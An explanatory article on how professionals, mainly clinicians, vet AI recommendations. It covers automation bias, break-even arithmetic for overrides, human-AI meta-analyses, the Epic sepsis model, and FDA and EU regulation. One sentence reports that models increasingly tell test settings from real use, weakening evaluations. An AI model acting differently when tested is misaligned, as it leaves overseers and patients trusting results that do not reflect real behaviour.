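# How clinicians, pilots and other professionals vet AI recommendations

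## What a professional check is and when it improves a decision

Clinicians, pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators increasingly receive recommendations from AI systems. An AI recommendation proposes a specific diagnosis, treatment, manoeuvre or other action, which a person may accept, change or reject. That person usually cannot inspect all the reasoning behind the proposal but is still answerable for the outcome. The professional check is what the person does between reading the recommendation and acting on it, such as looking over the data, comparing the advice with other evidence and deciding whether to follow it. Hospitals, airlines and lawmakers treat this check as a safeguard, but it can also make decisions worse, because the professional may reject good advice.

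Suppose a clinician in a primary-care clinic examines a feverish child. She types her findings into a program built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text to answer open-ended questions in ordinary language. The program suggests pneumonia and recommends an antibiotic and a dose. Other patients are waiting, and she has a few minutes to prescribe the drug, change the dose, or decide that the child has something else. Software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations is called clinical decision support.

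*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), an article on how AI errors reach patients, describes a review of 1,469 patient encounters in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful LLM recommendations in 115 of the encounters. Of those 115 recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians stopped at most 48, fewer than half. In 118 encounters, a pre-existing risk disappeared completely, so a clinic that switched the software off might also lose some benefit.

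### How a check goes wrong

If the clinician prescribes the antibiotic and the recommendation was wrong, she has made a commission error by acting on incorrect automated advice. An omission error occurs when, for example, the program raises no warning about meningitis, so she doesn't look for it and misses it. Either error can result from automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that this bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is mentally demanding and the system seems authoritative. Gitau is writing about pathologists who classify bone marrow cells, but the same conditions can easily arise in a crowded clinic.

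Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Judging an override, a professional's decision not to follow a recommendation, therefore requires knowing whether the recommendation was right.

Nobody can apply that last definition with certainty before the outcome is known. It also means that over-reliance does not prove automation bias. If a system has been right 98 times in 100, and nothing in a case suggests that it is wrong this time, following its advice is sensible. Someone who does so will still accept every piece of wrong advice that looks like that. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) takes up a related complaint by Hullman and colleagues that some laboratory experiments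 give participants no means of identifying the correct answer, so even an ideally rational person would fail. Such experiments can make people look more gullible than they are.

A check requires more than a person's presence. According to recent work on medical oversight cited by Sebin and Karaman Sebin, clinicians need the knowledge to judge the output, enough mental capacity to think about it, the authority to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene. A clinician with three minutes and a full waiting room may have the authority but little of the rest.

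### Why the reasoning is hidden, and what she can still check

Part of the trouble is that an LLM computes its answer from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read a rule such as "fever and fast breathing, therefore pneumonia" from them. A vendor may also keep the training data, the model itself, or the instructions it places before the clinician's text as trade secrets. The program may also use inputs that the clinician never sees, such as an old laboratory value in the patient's record.

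An LLM readily gives reasons for its advice, but it generates them in much the same way as the advice itself, so a fluent sentence about the child's breathing rate may not describe what produced the recommendation. How much explanations help in practice is disputed.

Some software hides a model's uncertainty by design. Gitau gives the example of a model that assigns a borderline bone marrow cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a different, precursor cell. The distinction matters because the share of plasma cells in the marrow helps decide whether a patient has multiple myeloma, a cancer whose treatment may involve demanding chemotherapy. If the screen shows only "plasma cell" and leaves out the probabilities, the pathologist can't see that the model rated the two cell types almost equally likely.

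The clinician with the feverish child can still check the inputs first, since that is quick. If someone entered the child's weight as 41 kilograms instead of 14, the dose will be wrong however good the model is. She can also check whether the case falls within the program's operational domain, the stated conditions under which it has been shown to work. If the developer tested the program only on adults, its advice about a two-year-old falls outside that domain.

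Professionals can also check the system's track record, meaning how often it has been right on similar cases. It helps if the system is well calibrated, so that it is right in about 70% of the cases where it expresses 70% confidence. But Gitau points out that a good average can conceal consistent failure on one kind of case, such as the abnormal plasma cells most common in aggressive disease. The labels used to score the system may also be unreliable, since experienced haematologists disagree about borderline cells. A model that scores 94% has agreed with one particular set of labels 94% of the time. Records can also go out of date, because an old test result may not hold for a new software version. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in which 44.9% had gone through software-version updates.

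The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading general-purpose systems as "jagged", meaning that a system may succeed at a hard task and fail at one that looks simpler. Success on difficult diagnoses is therefore weaker evidence than a clinician might expect that a system will get easy ones right. According to the report, models also distinguish test settings from real use more often than before, which makes test results a less reliable guide to how they will behave in practice.

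The last check is whether the recommendation fits independent evidence. The clinician can count the child's breaths, listen to the chest, run a malaria test or ask a colleague. Asking the same program again, or reading its summary of the notes, is not an independent check because it may repeat the original mistake. She can estimate roughly how often the program will be wrong from its scope and track record, but she needs the inputs and the independent evidence to find out whether this recommendation is wrong.

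### The arithmetic of checking

Let a be the probability that the AI's recommendation is right. Let h1 be the probability that the final decision is right when the AI was right, and let h0 be the probability that the final decision is right when the AI was wrong. The overall accuracy of the final decisions is

a·h1 + (1 − a)·h0

Here a·h1 is the good advice that survives the check, and (1 − a)·h0 is the bad advice that the professional puts right. Anyone who accepted every recommendation unread would be right with probability a. Subtracting a from the expression above shows that the check beats plain acceptance only if

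(1 − a)·h0 > a·(1 − h1)

On the left is the share of all cases that the professional rescues. On the right is the share that he or she spoils.

For example, in 1,000 cases with a = 0.90, the AI is right in 900 and wrong in 100. If the clinician wrongly overrides 5% of the good advice, she gets 45 of those cases wrong, so she has to correct more than 45 of the 100 bad recommendations to be more accurate than the AI alone. Correcting 60 raises accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but correcting only 30 lowers it to 88.5%, which is worse for patients than following the AI every time.

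The same 5% costs more as the AI improves, because there is more good advice to spoil and less bad advice to catch:

| AI accuracy (a) | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Good recommendations spoiled per 1,000, at a 5% rate | Share of wrong recommendations she must correct to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 300 | 35 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
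| 0.98 | 20 | 49 | 245%, which is impossible |

At a = 0.98, she turns 49 correct decisions into wrong ones and has only 20 errors to find, so her check adds more errors than it removes even if she catches all 20.

The professional's doubt is like a diagnostic test for AI error. Rearranging the inequality gives h0/(1 − h1) > a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 90% of the time, she must be more than nine times as likely to fix a bad recommendation as to spoil a good one. If it is right 98% of the time, she must be more than 49 times as likely. She should still check a very accurate system, but override it only on strong evidence, such as a dose that is plainly ten times too high. If she spoils 0.5% of good advice instead of 5%, then even at a = 0.98 she improves on the AI's accuracy by correcting about a quarter of its errors.

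Spotting an error counts towards h0 only if the final decision is right. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, but a clinician who correctly doubts "pneumonia" and then settles on another wrong diagnosis has not improved accuracy. Replacing a good treatment with an equally good one does no harm. Also, a is an average, so a program that is right 98% of the time overall may be right only 80% of the time with infants. For infants, checking makes up for the 5% rate once she corrects more than a fifth of the errors. Knowing where the system is weak is much more useful than being suspicious of it in general.

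In a rough calculation from the Kenyan figures, a is about 92% if every encounter without a harmful recommendation counts as good advice, which is a generous assumption. The clinicians stopped at most 48 harmful recommendations. On accuracy alone, they did better than accepting all the advice only if they spoiled the decision in fewer than 48 of the 1,354 encounters with good advice, or about 3.5%. Judging a check requires knowing how much good advice is lost as well as how much bad advice is caught.

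### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far every wrong decision has counted the same, which is rarely true in a clinic or a cockpit. Let L0 be the harm that the professional prevents by correcting a wrong recommendation, and L1 the harm that he or she causes by spoiling a right one. The check then reduces total harm if

(1 − a)·h0·L0 > a·(1 − h1)·L1

Only the ratio of the two harms matters. With a = 0.98 and a 5% rate of spoiling good advice, the check was not worthwhile when judged by accuracy alone. But if the bad recommendations are dangerous overdoses and a mistaken override only delays relief by a few hours, L0 might be ten times L1. The clinician then needs to correct only about 25% of the errors for the check to be worth having, even though it lowers the percentage of right decisions.

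Wrongly rejecting good advice can also do more harm than following bad advice. Suppose it does three times the harm, as when the program correctly calls for urgent treatment and its false alarms lead only to a short course of an unnecessary drug. At a = 0.90, a clinician who wrongly rejects 5% of good advice would have to correct 135% of the errors to break even, which is impossible. A sharper example from aviation is the resolution advisory, an instruction from an aircraft's collision-avoidance system to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. A pilot who rejects a correct advisory may collide with another aircraft before there is time to reconsider.

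The inequality does not include the time the check takes. Minutes spent on the feverish child are not available to the next patient, and a full accounting would subtract them.

### Alerts for rare conditions

A single accuracy figure can mislead badly when what matters is rare. Gitau notes that plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a marrow smear when doctors first assess a patient, so a model can score well overall by recognising all the other cells and still do poorly on the plasma cells, which the diagnosis depends on.

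Suppose a system gives alerts for a condition that 2% of patients have. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it flags 80% of patients with the condition, and its specificity is 90%, meaning it gives no alert for 90% of patients without it. Out of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition, and the system flags 16 of them and misses 4. It also flags 98 of the 980 patients who do not have the condition. Of the 114 alerts, 16 are correct, or about 14%.

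Overall, the system is right about 898 patients in 1,000, while a useless system that never sounded an alert would be right about 980. The overall figure is therefore the wrong value of *a* to use, and it makes sense to calculate *a* separately for alerts and silences.

For alerts, a is 0.14. Accepting every alert would mean treating 98 people for something they do not have, and almost any informed check improves on that. A clinician who wrongly dismisses 10% of the true alerts needs to dismiss only about 2% of the false ones to break even on accuracy. But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and their harms may differ. There are 98 false alarms for every 16 true ones, so if she could only act on every alert or ignore them all, acting would be better whenever a missed case does more than about six times the harm of a false alarm.

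By contrast, the system is right about 882 of the 886 patients it does not flag, or 99.5%. If the clinician investigated even 1% of the healthy ones, that would mean about nine unnecessary investigations in pursuit of four missed patients. Finding one of the four would justify the effort only if a missed case were about nine times as harmful as a needless investigation, which may well be true for a dangerous disease. But the example shows why omission errors are so hard to prevent by general vigilance, because nothing on the screen distinguishes the four missed patients from the other 882.

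### What the pooled experiments found

The formula can be used to work out when a check could be worthwhile, but experiments are needed to show whether checks are worthwhile in practice. The answer depends heavily on what researchers compare the person-plus-AI combination with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes human augmentation, where the combination does better than the person alone, from synergy, where it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is not enough to show that checking a recommendation beats simply accepting it, but it is the more relevant standard where law or ethics rules out full automation.

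Their meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The evidence is dated, since most of the systems were not generative AI. But in more than 95% of them, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, which is the arrangement discussed here. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

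The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. This is partly because a stronger AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more good advice to overrule by mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people who are good at a task are probably better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

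A set of experiments illustrates this, using the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The formula implies that the bird classifiers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never rejected a correct answer. The review readers must have rejected at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. The participants were crowdworkers, so the percentages should not be applied to doctors or pilots, but the mechanism does not depend on who the participants were.

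Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI alone, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments had measured the AI working alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the three researchers audited just 30 papers at each stage. It would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers, but the direction of the results is the same in two largely separate bodies of research.

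Berger and colleagues think the pessimism is overdone. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave participants a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 provided such feedback. The pooled score against the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, though neither figure was credibly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The objection is still fair, because a person who never learns which overrides were mistakes has little chance of improving h1 or h0. Working professionals get more experience than the participants did, but outcomes in medicine often arrive late or not at all, and Berger and colleagues warn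 that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning.

Studies conflict on whether LLMs help doctors. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, access to an LLM did not improve physicians' diagnostic accuracy over conventional methods, although the LLM alone outperformed the physicians. McDuff and colleagues, however, found that physicians did improve with an LLM. Both findings appear in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, a comparison of medical summaries. A 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues pooled studies of human–LLM collaboration in clinical medicine. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin's summary of it, the potential benefits depended on the task, and there was substantial uncertainty across outcomes.

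Much of the clinical literature doesn't measure enough to show whether a professional check improves a decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. About 86% reported positive findings, but few measured the effects on patients. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. The other 31 can show whether the AI helped the clinicians, but not whether the clinicians' check improved on the AI's own results.

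## Testing clinical tools before and after clinicians rely on them

A clinician who wants to know how often a program is wrong has to rely on tests that other people ran, usually before she first saw it. Those tests supply a, the probability in the arithmetic above that a recommendation is right, and define the operational domain. Developers normally start with old patient records and work towards live patients, and a tool can do well at one stage and fail at the next. US law requires developers to submit some tools for regulatory review before clinicians use them, but not others.

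### From old records to live patients

A retrospective test is the cheapest. The developer sets aside some records of patients whose outcomes are already known, runs the model on them and counts the errors. This shows whether the model has learned anything that applies to new patients at the same hospital, and the developer can repeat it in an afternoon for each new version. The test can't show how clinicians will respond to the advice. It can also overstate the model's accuracy, because an old record may include information that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction, or that is there only because a doctor already suspected the diagnosis.

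Medical Device Network reported in 2025 that developers had evaluated many of the 1,250 AI devices then on the US market mainly through retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers such tests useful as a baseline but says they do not predict how a device will behave as conditions in the clinic change.

External validation is a harder test that uses data from places or periods the developers did not use to build the model, so it can reveal that the model has learned one hospital's practices instead of the signs of a disease.

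### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure at this stage involves a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want a warning. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from data in the patient's record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about its accuracy.

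Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019 and found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

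With the alert threshold at a score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those, or 12%, involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. The alerts were correct about as rarely as in the invented example above, but the absence of an alert was much less reassuring, since about one unflagged stay in 18 involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of the sepsis cases, whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time. These were the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

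The study covered one hospital system and did not measure whether patients did better or worse when clinicians saw the alerts. Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning hospitals do before they switch the model on. The objection is fair for the alert threshold, but moving the threshold does not change the area under the curve.

A later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), suggests part of the explanation. The model ranked patients with sepsis above patients without it 87% of the time when the study used scores from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before a clinician ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis therefore came from signs that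 clinicians already suspected an infection, and an alert that draws on a clinician's own orders is not independent evidence for the diagnosis she suspects.

According to *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022), Epic has since changed the model to use a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The 2021 figures describe the old version, so a hospital running a newer one needs its own figures.

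### Running the tool where nobody can see it

A hospital can get those figures through shadow deployment, which means running the system on live cases without showing its output to the people making the decisions. This shows whether laboratory values reach the model on time and in the right units, how many alerts a ward would receive on a busy day, and how often the tool is right about local patients. Because clinicians never see the advice, it can't alter the outcomes the hospital uses to score the tool. But this also means that a shadow run measures only a, since h1 and h0 depend on what clinicians do with the advice.

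Shadow runs may also need to last longer than a hospital would like. In the earlier example of a condition that 2% of patients have, a run of 1,000 patients includes only about 20 with the condition. If the system flags 16 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. Estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points either way takes about 246 patients with the condition, or about 12,300 patients in all. A hospital that wants a separate figure for infants will need an even longer run.

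The hospital uses these results in a local check to decide whether and how to switch the tool on. It compares its patients with those in the developer's studies, confirms that its equipment and records supply the inputs the model needs, and chooses an alert threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cases, so staff have to decide how many alerts they can act on.

Only a prospective trial, in which clinicians use the tool on real patients and researchers follow what happens, can show whether care improves. Ideally researchers assign the tool at random, often to whole wards, because a doctor who learns something from it with one patient will carry that over to the next. They should also record how the AI would have done alone. Even a good trial tests only one version of the software in hospitals with a particular level of staffing, so a hospital with half the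 nurses may not get the same benefit from the same alerts.

### Drift, and why it is hard to see

A tool's accuracy can change after launch, which is known as drift. This can happen when the hospital starts to admit older patients, a laboratory replaces its analyser, or the vendor updates the model. Staff can look for drift by repeating the original tests, asking clinicians to review a sample of outputs, or watching for changes in the inputs and the number of alerts.

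Once clinicians act on a tool's alerts, they change the outcomes that the hospital uses to score it. Suppose the tool flags 114 patients, 16 of whom would develop the condition without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents it in six. The records will then show 10 correct alerts instead of 16, and the share of correct alerts will appear to have fallen from 14% to 9%. The share fell because the alerts worked, and the model itself has not changed. A hospital that adjusted the model in response might make it worse. To tell whether a drop comes from successful treatment or from a less accurate model, the hospital has to look at what clinicians did after each alert.

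Small samples also make it hard to detect an update that makes a tool worse. For example, an update might raise the share of harmful recommendations from 1% to 3% at a hospital where clinicians review 100 outputs a month. If the hospital investigates whenever reviewers find three or more harmful outputs in a month, it will miss the increase in about 42% of months. Before the update, the same rule would have raised a false alarm in about 8% of months. Sampling can catch slow or large changes, but a hospital shouldn't expect it to catch a bad update within days.

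### When US law treats the software as a device

Which tests a developer has to show to a US regulator depends first on whether its software is a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support out of the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exclusion. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

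1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
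4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria concern the kind of data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses it is a device. The third excludes software for patients and software that replaces or directs the professional's judgement.

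Under the fourth criterion, software can avoid regulation only if clinicians can independently check its recommendations. FDA recommends that developers meet this criterion by stating the intended user and patients, listing the required inputs and their necessary quality, and describing in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The description should cover the underlying data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether they apply to their patients. The output should also identify missing or corrupted inputs and other unknowns about the case. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and even if it is proprietary, but developers may use another approach that allows the same independent review.

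Two of the agency's examples show how much a tool's classification as a device depends on what the clinician can see. In one, software takes a patient's cancer diagnosis and demographics, searches a database of clinical studies, and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs. It shows the full study reports with a summary of each one's strength, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and gives both the basis for the ranking and the drug label warnings. The use isn't urgent, and the oncologist has the time and training to assess the studies. This software meets all four criteria, so it is not a device.

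The other program ranks treatments for depression in much the same way. It also discloses its inputs, and its use isn't urgent. But it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient or the warnings on the labels. A psychiatrist therefore can't review the basis of the ranking, so the software is a device. The developer could make it a non-device by changing what it shows, without changing the algorithm.

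### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version. It reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions from two pages, making them consistent with the earlier revision.

The most practical change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 FDA read the word "recommendations" in the statute as requiring a list of options. The law firm Covington points out that developers then seemed to need a list even where only one option made clinical sense. FDA has kept that reading but now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, which is similar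 to the program in the feverish child's clinic. The clinic program's developer would be relying on FDA's decision not to enforce the requirements instead of a statutory exemption, and FDA does not explain how to decide when only one option is appropriate.

FDA also now considers urgency mainly under the fourth criterion, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. In 2022 it treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion, which critics said had no basis in the statute. The change makes little practical difference. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new leniency, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. So does software that analyses patient information and sounds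 an alarm for sepsis, a description that fits the Epic model, although FDA names no product. Covington notes that the agency still does not define "time-critical".

FDA bases its reasoning on automation bias, which it argues grows in urgent situations because users can't adequately consider other information. FDA now uses this argument to support the fourth criterion, where it fits better because it concerns whether a person is able to check a recommendation.

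The criterion is weak because it depends on what a clinician could review, and she may not review it. FDA says that some developers may need to run usability tests, but it does not require evidence that clinicians catch errors. The Kenyan clinicians were free to overrule the program but did not overrule most of its harmful advice. The guidance also contains very little about AI. It mentions AI techniques as one approach that a developer might describe, but, as Covington observes, it does not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. It is much harder for a developer to show how an LLM applied its logic to one child than to describe the model's training and test results in plain language.

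### FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it. Generative systems are difficult to regulate because users can type anything into them, their answers vary, and their behaviour can change with a new model, prompt or safety filter.

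The FDA proposes to assess risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, gives the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a person with chest pain on whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, though both are "just information". Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

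FDA would judge how strongly an output directs action by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the assessed risk. It would assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. It would count needless hospital referrals as harm, as well as missed emergencies. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is asking whether tools carry more risk when used by generalists than by specialists, who may be better able to judge the output. In the terms used earlier, the consequence axis resembles L0, the harm a professional prevents by correcting wrong advice. Neither axis measures L1, the harm she does by rejecting right advice.

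To evaluate tools before sale, FDA borrows from the way the medical profession examines and licenses clinicians. Examiners test a doctor's knowledge and reasoning rather than every case she might meet, and supervisors then watch her practise. FDA would begin with benchmarking, which means large-scale testing without patients. It would test the finished product as clinicians would use it, not only the underlying model. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope when someone tries to manipulate the tool, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses by weight and kidney function, and giving consistent answers when a question is rephrased. False confidence and refusing too much would both count as safety failures.

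Clinical confirmation would come next. FDA describes five approaches of increasing rigour:

- tests on records of real patients
- shadow deployment
- sessions with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- prospective studies, including randomised trials

The developer would choose an approach that suits the risk and justify it. FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the agency suggests comparing the output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice.

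The comparison with licensing has limits. Because AI abilities are "jagged", or uneven across tasks, a good exam result is weaker evidence for a program than for a doctor. Benchmarks available online may also have entered a model's training data, a problem FDA acknowledges. A tool that performs as well as the median clinician on its own may still make clinicians' decisions worse when they use it. Of FDA's five approaches, only a prospective study in which clinicians use the tool would measure this effect directly.

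In its most consequential proposal, FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before authorising a device if the manufacturer monitors it more closely after sale. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for drift. Manufacturers might also agree in advance which changes they could make without a new application. Many manufacturers build on another company's model, which that company may change on its own initiative, and FDA asks how they would notice such a change.

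### The competing comments

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA received more than 500 comments. The main dispute is over how much evidence should be gathered before a tool is sold and who should gather the rest.

Innolitics supports the shift to monitoring. It argues that a study before sale captures one version of a device in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The company makes its money by taking such products through FDA and has promoted this shift since 2024. Its argument is strongest for rare failures and software that changes often, and weakest for common, serious errors, which a shadow run could have found before any patient was at risk. Monitoring also works only if someone establishes what the right answer was,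 and a modest monthly sample can miss a tripling of harm (see the figures above).

It is uncertain whether FDA would go through with it. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has offered to accept evidence gathered after sale to fill gaps for other devices, but in her experience has been reluctant to do so. She thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit within existing procedures, but those for monitoring may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* goes further, arguing that the whole approach would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

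In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports using the two axes to guide decisions about risk and evidence but opposes making them a new classification system. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two companies might otherwise place similar products differently on the axes, and it warns that sharp boundaries would tempt manufacturers to design around the categories. It also objects to the term "competency", which suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers testing the specific tasks a device performs and reporting where the device is unreliable, which would also help clinicians know when to check its output more carefully. The Chamber also wants FDA to say when shadow deployment alone produces enough evidence.

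Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to answer for the safety and performance of their tools. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This is convincing for the model itself, because only the developer can inspect its training data and updates. But a developer can't easily know how a tool performs on one hospital's patients, or what the staff do with its advice, unless the hospital helps to measure it.

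*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) described a similar, earlier split between AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, which thought FDA's existing powers were sufficient, and the American College of Radiology, which wanted new pathways. When FDA asked in September 2025 how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices, AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements, MedTech Dive reported. If that view prevailed and FDA also accepted weaker evidence before sale, patients would be treated with less-proven devices without the monitoring meant to compensate for the weaker evidence.

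Products are arriving in the meantime. MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc is a narrow LLM tool that works under clinicians' supervision. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two tools that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists to review. In 2026, both received FDA's Breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale. The article also reports that FDA intends to turn the discussion into formal guidance.

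### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for advice that a clinician can review. Software that a developer intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a device, even if the reasons for its advice are clear. If it informs such decisions, it is at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess the manufacturer before a product in class IIa or above goes on sale. A program that recommended an antibiotic for the feverish child would therefore need outside review in the EU but might not in the US.

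The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These systems include AI devices that a notified body must assess. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, clinical AI reaches the EU market mainly through device law. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed revising the device rules so that most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices.

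### What hospitals have to verify for themselves

Where no regulator reviews a tool, the hospital's own check may be the only independent test it gets. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on this check, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (2025). It asks hospitals to find out how the vendor tested the tool and whether the test population resembled their own patients, to validate the tool locally, and to monitor it after launch, with closer attention to tools that influence clinical decisions. It also encourages hospitals to report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. The guidance is voluntary and leaves hospitals to decide how large a sample is enough.

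A hospital can do little of this if the vendor does not share its test results. Under a 2024 rule from the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), developers of certified health records software must give users facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, uses to avoid, training data, and any external validation. Hospitals that bought the first Epic sepsis model had no such right. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation.

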